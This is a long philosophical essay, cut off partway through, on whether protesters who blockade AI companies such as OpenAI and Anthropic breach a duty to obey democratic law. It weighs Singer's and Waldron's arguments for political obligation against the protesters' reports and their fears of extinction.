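# The duty to obey democratic law and protesters who blockade AI companies

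## What have AI protesters done, and what is the objection to it?

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law because it is the law of one's own political community. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone has such a duty. Many who defend it appeal to democracy, arguing that if every citizen had an equal say in making a law, even those who wanted a different one must obey it. A small group of activists in San Francisco is a hard case for that view. They believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, and since 2024 they have broken the law by blocking the doors of companies that build it.

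The best-documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025 at the headquarters of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The protesters belonged to Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had founded the year before. Brian Krans, who photographed the scene, reports in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* that Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors. Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles and locked it, and several people sat down in front, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than forty years. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors* (2026), police told the protesters that they were on private property and could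 carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle.

Neither KQED nor the District Attorney says how long the blockade lasted. Stop AI (2025) had advertised a "legal protest" from 2 to 4 pm, but also said that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting at the doors. The blockade probably lasted an afternoon at most. Whom the chain kept out matters more, and the accounts differ on this. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reports that three members chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work. KQED and the District Attorney both say that the chain was on the doors and the people were in front of it, and KQED adds that the offices were closed that day.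 This version is better supported, and if it is right, the chain can have stopped very little work.

Stop AI demanded that the United States government shut down OpenAI and every other company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that is smarter than human experts in every technical field), and permanently ban AGI. It also wanted federal protection for whistleblowers and an FBI investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

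### The other blockades, and the lawful protests

The February action was part of a campaign that Stop AI had announced in advance. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of the organisers announced a first sit-in for noon on 21 October 2024 at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street. The protesters expected police to arrest them, and planned to return to the gate after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they planned to plead necessity, a legal defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm.

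The post contains two aims that are in tension. One is to halt the work physically, since, according to the post, a small group that kept barricading offices and data centres could "very easily" stop the development of AGI. The other is to get attention and show a worried public that it can act. The organiser's explanation leans towards attention, describing the blockade as a way to be a thorn in OpenAI's side and relying on many communities acting together to stop the development itself.

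The group seems to have carried out much of that plan. Reichstadter has said that members blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February". KQED reports that some of them were already facing charges over 2024 protests when they chained the doors in 2025. On 4 December 2025 police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again, for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from the premises. Such an order is harder to dismiss than a general law against trespass, because a judge had addressed it to him personally.

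The next reported blockade came on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) puts the arrests at "around four". Most of the crowd did nothing illegal. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes a first rally, where former employees of AI companies called for regulation, and a separate sit-in that Stop AI began at noon in front of the entrance. At the request of the building's owner, police arrested four of the people sitting there, including Reichstadter, took them to a station and issued citations. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw at least four protesters in handcuffs by 2:30 pm,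 so the sit-in lasted about two and a half hours.

Other people have occupied or blocked buildings over AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 student activists entered the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office and stayed for two hours. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which opposes AI, organised the protest. One student organiser spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that technology companies buy. In New York, about a dozen people entered Anthropic's lobby some ten days before the share sale to protest against it and against AI billionaires (photographed in Pak 2026, *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*). On the day of the sale, police arrested at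 least four people who tried to block the front door of the Nasdaq building. Their complaints were about pension money, surveillance and war, according to Wilkins (2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). These actions make a useful comparison because they raise the same question about obedience, but nobody can defend them as attempts to prevent human extinction.

Many people who want AI development to stop or slow down keep within the law. On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 American cities and on college campuses joined a walkout to demand a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that about two dozen of them stood outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Stop AI holds lawful protests too. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026)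 describes its members gathering and singing outside Anthropic's headquarters two days before the sit-in there.

Lawbreaking also divided the activists who fear extinction. Kirchner and Reichstadter came from PauseAI, a network that campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful systems. According to PauseAI, as reported in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, they founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." She described her own work, which that week was a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, as "democratic change through democratic means". Her description is close in spirit to the objection from democracy, but it isn't yet an argument that the people at OpenAI's doors had a duty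 to obey the law.

### Why they expect extinction

The blockaders fear that AI will cause human extinction. At a press conference in November 2025, Kaufmyn spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" and asked her listeners to imagine what they would do if they believed it. Kirchner said that nobody can prove that "something smarter than us will stay safe forever", and that humans have already caused the extinction of many less intelligent species. Stop AI repeated this argument in its notice for the February protest. It also cited a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 19 per cent, along with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". Reichstadter says the companies are pushing everyone towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". By November 2026 the fear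 had become more specific and centred on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) quotes Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who helped to block Anthropic's entrance, as saying that Anthropic was the company closest to it and calling the site a "crime scene".

The protesters don't all believe the same thing. The organiser who announced the October 2024 sit-in defended a risk above 99 per cent, but only over the long run. He or she also distrusted surveys of experts and thought the idea of AGI within a year made no sense. A commenter replied that only a fringe minority accept the 99 per cent figure, even among people who worry about AI. The size of the risk matters a great deal to whether it could outweigh a duty to obey. But defenders of the duty think it binds even people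 who are right, so on their view its existence doesn't depend on the size of the risk.

### Two complaints that are not this objection

People often say that the blockades don't work, and there is some evidence for this. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) found that the group had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco, and that no other news outlet came to its press conference on the morning of Kaufmyn's court appearance. Reichstadter disagrees, and says blocking the doors drew attention around the world.

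People also say that the blockades, or the beliefs behind them, are dangerous. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. She also pointed to November 2025, when Stop AI reported that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might use a weapon against employees of AI companies. He and the group have since parted. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is too easy to confuse campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force.

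Both complaints concern consequences, and better evidence could settle them. The objection from democracy doesn't depend on that evidence. Even if a blockade harmed nobody and persuaded Congress to act within a week, someone who accepts the objection would still say the protesters did wrong, because they set aside a rule that binds everyone else. And if the protesters never had a duty to obey, the objection doesn't apply to them, even if their blockade achieves nothing.

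### The ideas behind the objection

Political obligation is the duty to do something because the law of one's own political community requires it. This is narrower than the idea that people should mostly do what the law requires. Nearly everyone has good reason not to commit assault, for example, and would have it even if assault were legal. The duty is easier to see where the law makes the difference. A woman in Oslo pays her taxes to Norway even if she thinks Sweden would spend the money better. If she owes the money to Norway in particular, that is because Norway is her political community and its law requires her to pay.

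A duty like hers gives her what philosophers call a content-independent reason to obey, meaning one that holds, within limits, whatever the law requires. If a father tells his daughter to be home by eleven, she may think the time is silly and still owe him obedience. She would have had the same reason to obey if he had said half past ten, but she would have no reason to obey if he told her to rob the neighbours. The objection to Stop AI relies on this idea. If the protesters reply that they are right about AI, they are disputing the content of a decision, and a content-independent reason to obey can hold even when that content is wrong.

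Most defenders of the duty to obey democratic law treat it as pro tanto, meaning that it has real weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Promises work the same way. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a car crash on the way should stop and help. The promise still counted for something, so she owes the friend an explanation afterwards, and a mild preference for staying at home would not have justified breaking it.

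Civil disobedience is deliberate, public, principled and usually nonviolent lawbreaking that aims to change a law or policy. Parents who warn the council and then sit down in the road outside a school to get a pedestrian crossing are practising civil disobedience, unlike a driver who speeds down the same road hoping nobody sees. Stop AI's blockades fit the definition well in most respects. The group published the date and place of its first sit-in, it demands a change of government policy, and Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences". The blockades fit less well when they aim to stop the companies' work directly, whatever the government decides.

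### The objection, step by step

With those ideas in hand, the objection needs only a few lines:

1. When citizens disagree about what to allow, a fair procedure, such as a vote among elected representatives, settles what is permitted.
2. Those who lose owe obedience to the result, even when they are right about the matter in dispute.
3. People who blockade AI companies disobey.
4. So they wrong their fellow citizens, unless something defeats the duty.

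On this argument, the blockades wrong the other citizens, who kept to a democratic decision that some of them also disliked. OpenAI or the owner of a building can also complain about a blocked door, but that complaint doesn't depend on the country being a democracy. The argument shows only that the blockades are pro tanto wrong, so anyone who wants to condemn them outright has to show also that nothing defeats the duty to obey.

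The objection depends mainly on two philosophical claims, that a fair procedure settles what is permitted and that the losers have a duty to obey even when they are right. Peter Singer uses an argument about compromise between equals to explain why a fair vote would bind those who lost it. Jeremy Waldron addresses the harder case in which the losers are sure that the majority is wrong, and Thomas Christiano asks when democratic authority ends. Their critics doubt that a fair procedure can by itself create a duty to obey.

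The blockaders seem clearly to have disobeyed the law, and a jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespass and related offences in June 2026. But Stop AI objects to the building of AGI, not to trespass law. This raises the questions of whether the duty to obey covers trespass law when the protest is about AI, and whether someone who breaks trespass law has defied any democratic decision about AI.

The organiser of the October 2024 sit-in would also deny that the activists are a losing minority. The post cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, and accuses both OpenAI and the government of disregarding the people's will. But it concedes that most Americans probably don't feel strongly yet, and that answering a poll takes little effort. If that is right, the activists still have to win over the majority. The charge that blockaders wrong their fellow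 citizens is much easier to sustain if a blockade is an attempt to coerce that majority rather than an appeal to it.

The risk of human extinction is the most obvious reason the duty to obey might not hold. Whether it overrides the duty depends on how likely extinction is and how much a blockade can do to prevent it. Courts have faced a similar question in the necessity defence. Reichstadter had already invoked it before he locked the doors in February 2025, claiming a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives".

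## Why would a fair vote bind those who lost it? Singer's argument

In his first book, *Democracy and disobedience*, Peter Singer (1973) examines the common view that disobedience is much harder to justify in a democracy than in a dictatorship. He begins with simple, small-scale societies, develops a theory of political obligation in an ideal democracy, and only then asks how closely existing states resemble it. Starting small helps because everyone in a small group can see who had a say and who decided, and there are no police to make people obey whether they ought to or not.

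Suppose ten people live in a house with a walled yard, and some of them want to park cars there. Others, including Owen, think the weight will crack the old drain under the paving. The residents talk it over and vote seven to three to allow parking. The next morning Owen, who voted against it, chains the gate shut. The other two who voted against it complain but leave the gate alone. Has Owen wronged the people he lives with, and does it matter whether he is right about the drain?

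### Ten claims to decide

Singer's main argument is about power. Before the vote, each of the ten residents wants the final say over the yard, and none has a better claim to it than the others. Since they can't all have it, they need terms for settling their claims, and Singer asks which terms they could all accept.

They might let one person decide. Singer restates the argument in a later book, *Practical Ethics*, where he remarks that many people would accept a benevolent despot if they could choose the despot. But Owen and the car owners would disagree about whom to choose, because only Owen would want somebody who worries about drains. Whoever took charge, the other nine would have given up their claims and received nothing in return.

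They might instead leave the matter to the few who know most. Singer considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to better-educated citizens, and asks whether people could ever agree on who deserved them. His objection holds even if some people are wiser than others. Owen might be a plumber and know more about drains than the rest, but people who disagree about the drain will probably also disagree about whose opinion to trust. Those with fewer votes will then have a reason to resist the result.

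An equal vote avoids both problems. Each resident gives up the claim to decide alone, on condition that the others do the same, and gets one vote in exchange. Nobody can ask for more without asking someone else to accept less. Singer calls this a "fair compromise between competing claims to power" and thinks it is the only compromise acceptable to everybody.

Singer thinks peace is a reason to respect any established and peaceful way of ending disputes, including the rulings of a king's court. He says that cowboys who settle matters of honour at poker do better than cowboys who shoot each other. He thinks a democratic decision has some extra weight because nobody had greater ultimate power over it than anybody else.

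Singer's argument makes one vote each the fair compromise only where people haven't agreed on some other way to share power. If all ten residents are happy to let the plumber decide about drains, they can do that. Singer also says that in an ideal feudal society, where vassals accepted their rank as natural, nobody would have challenged the lord, so there would have been no need for a compromise, but he thinks those times won't return.

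The feudal case is awkward for Singer, though, because it suggests that people are entitled to an equal vote only because they no longer accept less. A vassal brought up to think himself inferior surely has as good a claim as his lord, even if it never occurs to him to make it. Singer can avoid this by saying that people have equal claims whether or not they press them. But then his argument rests on a moral premise about equality, which facts about what people will accept can't establish. Andrei Marmor argues for such a premise directly in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*. He holds that fairness is part of what makes a political authority legitimate, and that fairness requires political power to be distributed equally.

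An equal vote is also probably not the only fair settlement. Viehoff points out in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that people can preserve political equality by flipping coins or drawing lots. The ten residents could each write their choice on a slip of paper and draw one slip from a hat. There would be a 70 per cent chance of cars in the yard, but each resident would have the same one in ten chance of deciding, so nobody would have more power than anybody else. There may be good reasons to prefer the vote, such as that it takes account of all ten opinions rather than just one, but they go beyond equal power. This point doesn't help Owen, however, because the others would have had much the same complaint if he had lost the draw and then chained the gate.

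### What Owen takes from the others

They complain that Owen has kept the bargain only as far as it suited him. If he had won the vote, he would have expected the car owners to keep parking in the street. Now that he has lost, he takes back the claim to decide alone, which the other nine have given up. The vote was seven to three, but Owen has settled the matter for all ten, which gives him more than an equal share of power.

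On this account, Owen wrongs the other two losers as well as the seven who wanted to park. The other two gave up the same thing he did and disliked the result as much, but they stuck to it. By the same argument, a protester who blocks what a fair vote has allowed wrongs the winners and also everyone on the losing side who obeyed.

Viehoff objects to a close relative of this argument, which says that a person who disobeys a democratic decision gives his own judgement a special status that he denies to everybody else's. Viehoff thinks this misdescribes what the person is doing. Owen's reason for chaining the gate is that the drain will crack, not that he believes it will. If he is wrong about the drain, he had no good reason to chain the gate, and he can admit that. So he doesn't treat his own opinion as a reason for anyone to act, and he can't be favouring it over his housemates' opinions.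 Viehoff concludes that this appeal to fairness fails, though he defends a duty to obey democratic decisions on other grounds.

The objection works well against the claim that dissenters overrate their own opinions, but less well against a complaint about power. Whatever his reason, Owen controls what happens in the yard with the chain, and the other residents can object to that without making any claim about how he regards his own judgement.

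But a complaint about power fits some kinds of disobedience better than others. Suppose the house had voted to collect £20 from each resident to repair the paving, and one of the losers quietly didn't pay. She has been unfair to the others, who have to make up the difference, but unlike Owen, she hasn't made the house's decision for everyone. Blockades that work are more like what Owen did. But when Stop AI chained the doors of a closed office, the protesters can't have gained much control over anything.

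### Is voting a kind of consent?

Singer's second argument applies only to people who take part. He holds that someone who votes acquires an obligation like the one consent would create. Owen never said "I agree to be bound by the result", but he came to the meeting, argued about the drain and voted no. The others naturally took him to be settling the question with them, and relied on that when they accepted the count. If he now says he never agreed to anything, he has treated them badly, even if what he says is true.

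The argument from compromise applies to everyone who had an equal vote. The argument from participation gives those who voted a further reason to obey, though how much it adds is open to doubt. The best-known criticism of arguments from participation came a few years after Singer's, in Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Simmons mainly criticizes the political theorist John Plamenatz, who held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins, but much of the criticism also bears on Singer's argument.

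To consent, for Simmons, is to give somebody else a right to act that they would not otherwise have. A person can only do this knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily. It doesn't take words. In his example, the chairman of a company board proposes to move the next meeting from its usual Thursday to Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. The members say nothing, and by saying nothing they consent. But silence only counts under certain conditions:

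- The members know that the chairman is asking for their consent.
- They know how to object, and have a reasonable time to do it.
- It is clear when that time is over.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting doesn't cost them anything terrible.

If the chairman had told objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, nobody could have read anything into the silence.

Very few voters meet these conditions. Simmons thinks the average person registers and votes with little awareness of taking part in anything and no intention of consenting. A vote for a candidate usually shows approval, which is an attitude and not an act of consent. I can approve of my neighbour's plans for her garden without giving her any rights over mine. Elections also give voters no chance to refuse to be bound. In practice they can refuse only by leaving the country, which for most people means leaving their home, family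 and friends. Simmons quotes David Hume's comparison with a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

Singer can reply that he never claimed voting was consent, only that it creates a similar obligation. Simmons's account allows for this, because he separates acts that express consent from acts that merely "imply" it, and one way to imply consent is to do something that binds a person as if he had consented. His example is joining a baseball game, where many writers think a player has to accept the umpire's decisions although he never agreed to. Simmons accepts that this may be so, but says something other than consent would have to explain it, such as the unfairness of enjoying an arrangement's benefits while refusing its burdens.

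The main difficulty for Singer's second argument seems to be that it doesn't give an independent reason to obey democratic law. If Owen's vote binds him because it would be unfair to vote in the hope of winning and then ignore a loss, the argument depends on fairness, as the argument from compromise did. It may still add something, since overriding a procedure looks worse when done by someone who has used it than by someone who ignored it from the start.

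### People who abstain, and people who vote under protest

People who don't vote are a further problem for this argument. If people are bound only because they took part, a resident who stayed in her room during the meeting isn't bound. In a country, citizens who follow politics and vote every time would have a stronger duty to obey than citizens who never bother, and anybody could reduce their duty by staying at home on election day. McElroy, a critic of voting, accepts something like this. According to Crooked Timber's *vote if you want to and are willing to think carefully about* (2008), she argues that people who vote give up their right to complain about what the government does, much as somebody who agrees to play Russian roulette can't complain about getting shot. The post rejects both her analogy and the more familiar saying that people who *don't* vote have no right to complain.

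Plamenatz tried to close the gap by saying that people give a government their "indirect consent" whether they vote or abstain. But if both count as consent, nobody can withhold it, and consent no longer explains why anyone is bound. Simmons quotes a joke by Jeremy Bentham in which a sultan, who makes all the laws as the virtual representative of the people of Morocco, congratulates them on being bound only by laws that have their "virtual consent".

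Singer is better off relying on compromise to explain why the vote binds the resident who stayed in her room. She had a vote equal to everyone else's and chose not to use it. If she then chains the gate, she takes the decision away from nine people who were willing to share it with her, and her absence from the meeting doesn't make that any fairer.

Other people vote but make it clear that they don't accept the procedure. In *The ethics of not voting*, Dourado imagines that you come home to find gunmen about to execute your daughter. They offer to spare her if you roll a hundred dice and they all come up ones. You roll because you have no other way to save her. Nobody would say that you have consented to her execution or accepted dice as a legitimate way to decide whether she lives.

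The example shows that taking part in a procedure doesn't always bind people to its result. But the gunmen hold all the power and choose the odds, so their dice roll is very different from a fair vote. A closer case is a resident who announces before the meeting, "You'll do this whether I vote or not, so I'm voting, but I won't treat the result as binding." She has misled nobody. If voting binds people because others rely on what it seems to mean, her announcement cancels the obligation, and any resident could do the same. Yet it probably still seems wrong for her to chain the gate afterwards. The reason is that she had an equal share in the decision and wanted a bigger one, so her obligation also depends on the fairness of the compromise.

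### Majorities can be wrong

The argument from compromise doesn't require the seven to be good judges of drains. Singer writes in *Practical Ethics* that if 49 per cent of people can be wrong, so can 51 per cent. He also concedes part of Henry David Thoreau's complaint that voting is a kind of gaming with moral questions. Anyone who puts a moral question to a vote is gambling that the right answer will win, and will often lose. Singer still thinks that people who disagree do better to accept that gamble than to fight.

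Singer thinks the duty has substantial weight but is not absolute. He allows disobedience to a genuine majority decision in extreme circumstances, but Owen's drain is not nearly dangerous enough for that exception to apply.

He doesn't claim, either, that real governments are fair compromises. His theory of obligation is about an ideal democracy, and Singer goes on to ask why Western democracies fall short of it. The ten residents of the house voted on the yard itself, but citizens of a modern state hardly ever vote on a single question. They choose between what *Practical Ethics* calls "package deals". A voter who wants one policy may have to accept several others that she dislikes, and some popular policies aren't in any major party's package. Once elected, a majority of representatives may disagree with a majority of the people they represent. Singer gives the example of some American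 experiments on animals. He is reasonably confident that most people who saw the laboratory's videotapes on television would have opposed the experiments, but they never had a vote on the matter.

Voters have even less control over some decisions. Singer points out that the Supreme Court made the crucial American decision on abortion, and that a simple majority of voters could not reverse it. Those who opposed the decision in 1973 had therefore not lost a vote among equals. It could be reversed only by the Court, as happened in 2022, or by a constitutional amendment, which a minority can block.

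These gaps help some protesters more than others. Singer says that militants with a majority behind them can claim to be using illegal means to overcome flaws in the democratic machinery. Militants without a majority look like people trying to coerce it, and "all the weight of democratic tradition is against them". The Stop AI organiser who cited a poll on superintelligent AI was claiming majority support. But an opinion poll differs from the vote in the house, where people had heard the other side and knew they were making a decision.

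The gaps do not remove the duty altogether, either. Singer still thinks that someone living under the Nazis could justify breaking the law more easily than a citizen of a North American democracy can. The reasonable reading is that the duty weakens as power becomes less equal, so citizens of a flawed democracy owe its decisions less obedience than Owen owes his housemates' decisions, but more than anyone owes a dictator's. How much less is hard to say, and the argument from compromise gives no way to measure it.

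Singer ends the book with a short case study of Northern Ireland, which according to civilresistance.info applies his principles to the late 1960s. The case is a good test of them because Northern Ireland had elections and an elected parliament but was far from a fair compromise. Unionists, most of them Protestant, had governed without a break since 1921. Many adults who didn't own or rent a home had no vote in local elections, and some business owners had more than one. Most people in Londonderry were Catholic, but the ward boundaries gave Unionists control of the council. Civil rights marchers defied a government ban there in October 1968, and their movement's demands included "one man, one vote".

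On Singer's argument, those marchers had very little duty to accept the decisions of the councils they were protesting against. The duty to accept a defeat comes from having had an equal share of power, which is what they were asking for. With equal votes, Catholics would still have been a minority in Northern Ireland as a whole, and they would have kept losing if people kept voting along the same lines. It is hard to call that a fair bargain, even if the votes are counted correctly.

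### If Owen is right

Owen has no such excuse, because he had one of the ten votes, the residents voted on the exact question he cared about, and he may well be on the winning side next time. So on Singer's account, he wrongs the other nine by making a decision alone that they had agreed to share.

Suppose a surveyor lifts the paving a month later and finds that the drain would have collapsed under the first car, so Owen has saved everybody a large bill. On Singer's account, he has still wronged the residents in the same way, because they agreed to give way to the vote. They couldn't have agreed to give way to whoever turned out to be right about the yard, since that was what they disagreed about.

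Being right about the drain didn't entitle Owen to decide for his housemates. He might object that people who merely think they are right should obey, but that he actually was right. That matters for the drain, but a resident who was wrong about it and chained the gate would have taken the same decision away from the same nine people. The surveyor's report shows that Owen decided well, which gives his housemates a reason to forgive him.

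It still matters that Owen is right, because the duty to obey is only pro tanto and the damage to the drain is a real reason to disobey. But that reason is not very strong while he has other ways to prevent the damage. He could pay for a surveyor himself and ask for a second vote. He could even sit in the gateway for ten minutes with a sign and then move. Singer takes seriously the distinction between asking the majority to think again and forcing it, and such a brief protest would be closer to asking.

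Owen ought to take the chain off the gate, even though he still expects the drain to crack, because the residents voted as equals and he lost. If residents with cars had given themselves two votes each, he would have had no equal share of the decision to be content with, and the others could not accuse him of taking more than his share.

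## Why should a majority bind people who are sure it is wrong? Waldron's argument

A surveyor could settle the argument about Owen's drain by lifting the paving. Suppose the ten residents next argue about rent. Seven of them think everyone should pay the same, because the rooms are the same size. Ruth thinks people should pay in proportion to what they earn, although she earns more than most of the others and would pay more as a result. They have all thought about it and nobody is being selfish, but no inspection could show who is right. The rent is due on Friday, so they vote, and Ruth loses by seven to three. She is sure that the result is unjust. She also keeps the household accounts and could bill everyone by income anyway, so we need to explain why she shouldn't.

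The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that much of politics consists of arguments like this one. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, explains that Waldron models the idea on the "circumstances of justice", which go back to David Hume. People need rules of justice only because resources are limited and they care less about strangers than about themselves. If food and land were unlimited, nobody would have to ask what a fair share was. In much the same way, politics depends on people both needing a common decision and disagreeing about it. The residents can go on disagreeing about the meaning of *Hamlet* because they don't have to act together on the answer, as they do when they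 pay the rent.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron borrows John Rawls's idea of the "burdens of judgment", which is that some questions are so hard that conscientious people who reason well and talk freely will still answer them differently. He doesn't assume that the people who outvoted Ruth are stupid or greedy, and he doesn't deny that there is a truth about justice. He thinks the vote binds Ruth even if she is right about the rent.

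### Why count heads?

Thomas Hobbes also started from disagreement. As Eisgruber (2002) explains in *Democracy and Disagreement*, Hobbes thought people with rival ideas of justice would fight and any judge was better than none, so he gave the decision to a single absolute ruler. Waldron agrees that people need a way to decide, but wants it to respect everyone whose opinion it might override. In chapter 5 of *Law and Disagreement*, he argues that majority voting does this by giving each person's view equal weight.

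Counting votes equally can seem a strange way to respect people. Ruth has spent a week on the question and has an argument about luck and need. Her ballot records only her choice, and it counts the same as that of the man upstairs, who thought about it for a minute. But giving more weight to better arguments would run into the same problem as Mill's extra votes for the educated, because the residents would disagree about whose arguments were better.

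The political theorist Charles Beitz thought this idea of respect was too narrow. If nine residents vote that the tenth should do all the cleaning, having had a vote will be little comfort to him. Treating people as equals surely depends on what happens to them as well as on how the group decides. Eisgruber quotes Waldron's reply that this fuller idea of respect is "unusable in society's name" when people disagree. Ruth thinks equal rent shows too little respect for people on low pay, while others think charging by income shows too little respect for people who work long hours. If a decision counted only when it treated everyone with respect, the residents would have to settle this argument before they could vote on it.

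Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, gives a more formal defence, using a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. When there are only two options, majority decision is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It produces a decision, except in the rare case of a tie.
- It doesn't favour either option in advance.
- It gives nobody's vote more weight than anybody else's.
- It gives each vote as much weight as possible in the direction the voter wants.

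For example, if the house needed seven votes out of ten to change the rent, the rule would favour the current rent. But the theorem doesn't show that these are the right conditions, and the last of them matters a great deal.

### "But I am right"

Ruth can accept all this and still say that the others got the rent wrong. But the man upstairs would have said the same if he had lost. Waldron considers the rule that a legislature's decisions stand except when they violate rights. He rejects it because people disagree about when that happens, so the rule would restart the dispute that the decision was supposed to end.

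He also points out that people often separate the question of what to do from the question of who should decide. A passenger on a bus may judge better than a mother whether her child deserves a telling-off, but the decision is still the mother's. Similarly, Ruth thinks the rent should depend on income, but she may also think the house should charge equal rent because it voted for that. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox of democracy. Waldron replies that it can happen to anyone who has views about both what is right and who decides, such as a monarchist whose king makes a bad law.

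The argument shows that a society can't use "obey unless the majority is wrong" as a rule, because its members would apply it differently, but it doesn't follow that someone who really is right does wrong by disobeying. Ruth is deciding whether to send out her own version of the bills, not proposing a rule for the house. When Waldron imagines a citizen asking why she should put up with a decision she thinks is mistaken, he answers that she had the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. Latham-Gambi objects that this tells her only how democratic the procedure was, not why she should accept the result.

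Waldron can try to close the gap by appealing to respect for persons. If Ruth bills by income, she disregards the judgements of nine other people who had as good a claim to a say in the matter as she did. Viehoff's objection that a dissenter needn't think highly of his own opinion applies to Ruth as much as to Owen, but the others can still complain that she disregarded their votes. This version of Waldron's argument is close to Singer's, with an added explanation of why being certain about justice doesn't exempt anyone from the majority's decision.

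Latham-Gambi would close the gap differently. He thinks people affirm their commitment to the political community when they follow a law they dislike, because they are acting on what "we" have decided rather than what "I" believe. This explains why obedience is valuable, but it makes a weaker case against open disobedience, because a protester who breaks the law in public and accepts the punishment can say she is affirming her commitment too.

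### Which majorities?

Waldron thinks only some majorities can bind people. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he says that majority decisions make moral sense only if people have certain rights. Some of these rights are part of democracy itself, above all the right to take part on equal terms. Others, such as free speech and freedom of association, are needed for democratic decisions to have any legitimacy.

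Ronald Dworkin argued for a further condition, that a majority can bind people only if it takes their interests seriously. If terrorists let their hostage vote with them on what to do with him, he has no reason to accept the result. Waldron accepts a weaker form of this condition. The majority must try in good faith to work out what rights people have, but it doesn't have to reach the correct answer, since no political system always does.

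In the same article he lists four assumptions on which his argument depends:

1. Democratic institutions work reasonably well, and every adult can vote.
2. So do the courts.
3. Most people are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. They disagree in good faith about what those rights are.

The article is about judicial review, in which courts strike down laws that an elected legislature has passed, and doesn't discuss protesters. But its assumptions matter for disobedience too, because Waldron uses them to explain why someone who lost a vote should accept the result. He says the argument fails if any of them doesn't hold. He adds that this wouldn't automatically justify judicial review, since the judges might be as corrupt or prejudiced as the legislators. For the same reason, protesters who show that Congress works badly haven't shown that they should decide instead.

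The United States may not meet the first assumption. Waldron asks only for reasonable fairness, but he calls the way Americans draw electoral districts "disgraceful" and suggests that their legislatures may be a special, pathological case. Citizens also don't vote on bills themselves, but Waldron thinks a majority vote among representatives whom majorities elected comes reasonably close to a majority vote of everyone. Eisgruber is less sure, because voters choose between very few candidates, give no reasons for their votes and have little incentive to learn much about the issues.

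Waldron recognises some limits even where the assumptions hold. He agrees with Dworkin that people in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on whom to throw overboard, though they could vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. He also distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. Ruth lost the vote on rent, but equal rent saves her money. A resident on low pay who voted with her lost the vote and is also worse off under equal rent. Waldron sees a danger of majority tyranny when the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators outvoted black legislators to preserve white privilege.

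This distinction doesn't help the AI protesters much. If they have lost a vote about AI, they are a minority in that sense, but the majority hasn't singled them out for harm. A system that killed everyone would kill the people who voted for it, along with children and people in other countries, who had no vote. Waldron's argument gives those without a vote no reason to accept the result.

### Is majority rule open to dispute as well?

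The philosopher David Estlund made two objections to Waldron soon after the book came out. One of them, which Estlund (2000) sets out in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, is that Waldron seems committed to three claims that can't all be true:

1. Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis to which nobody can reasonably object.
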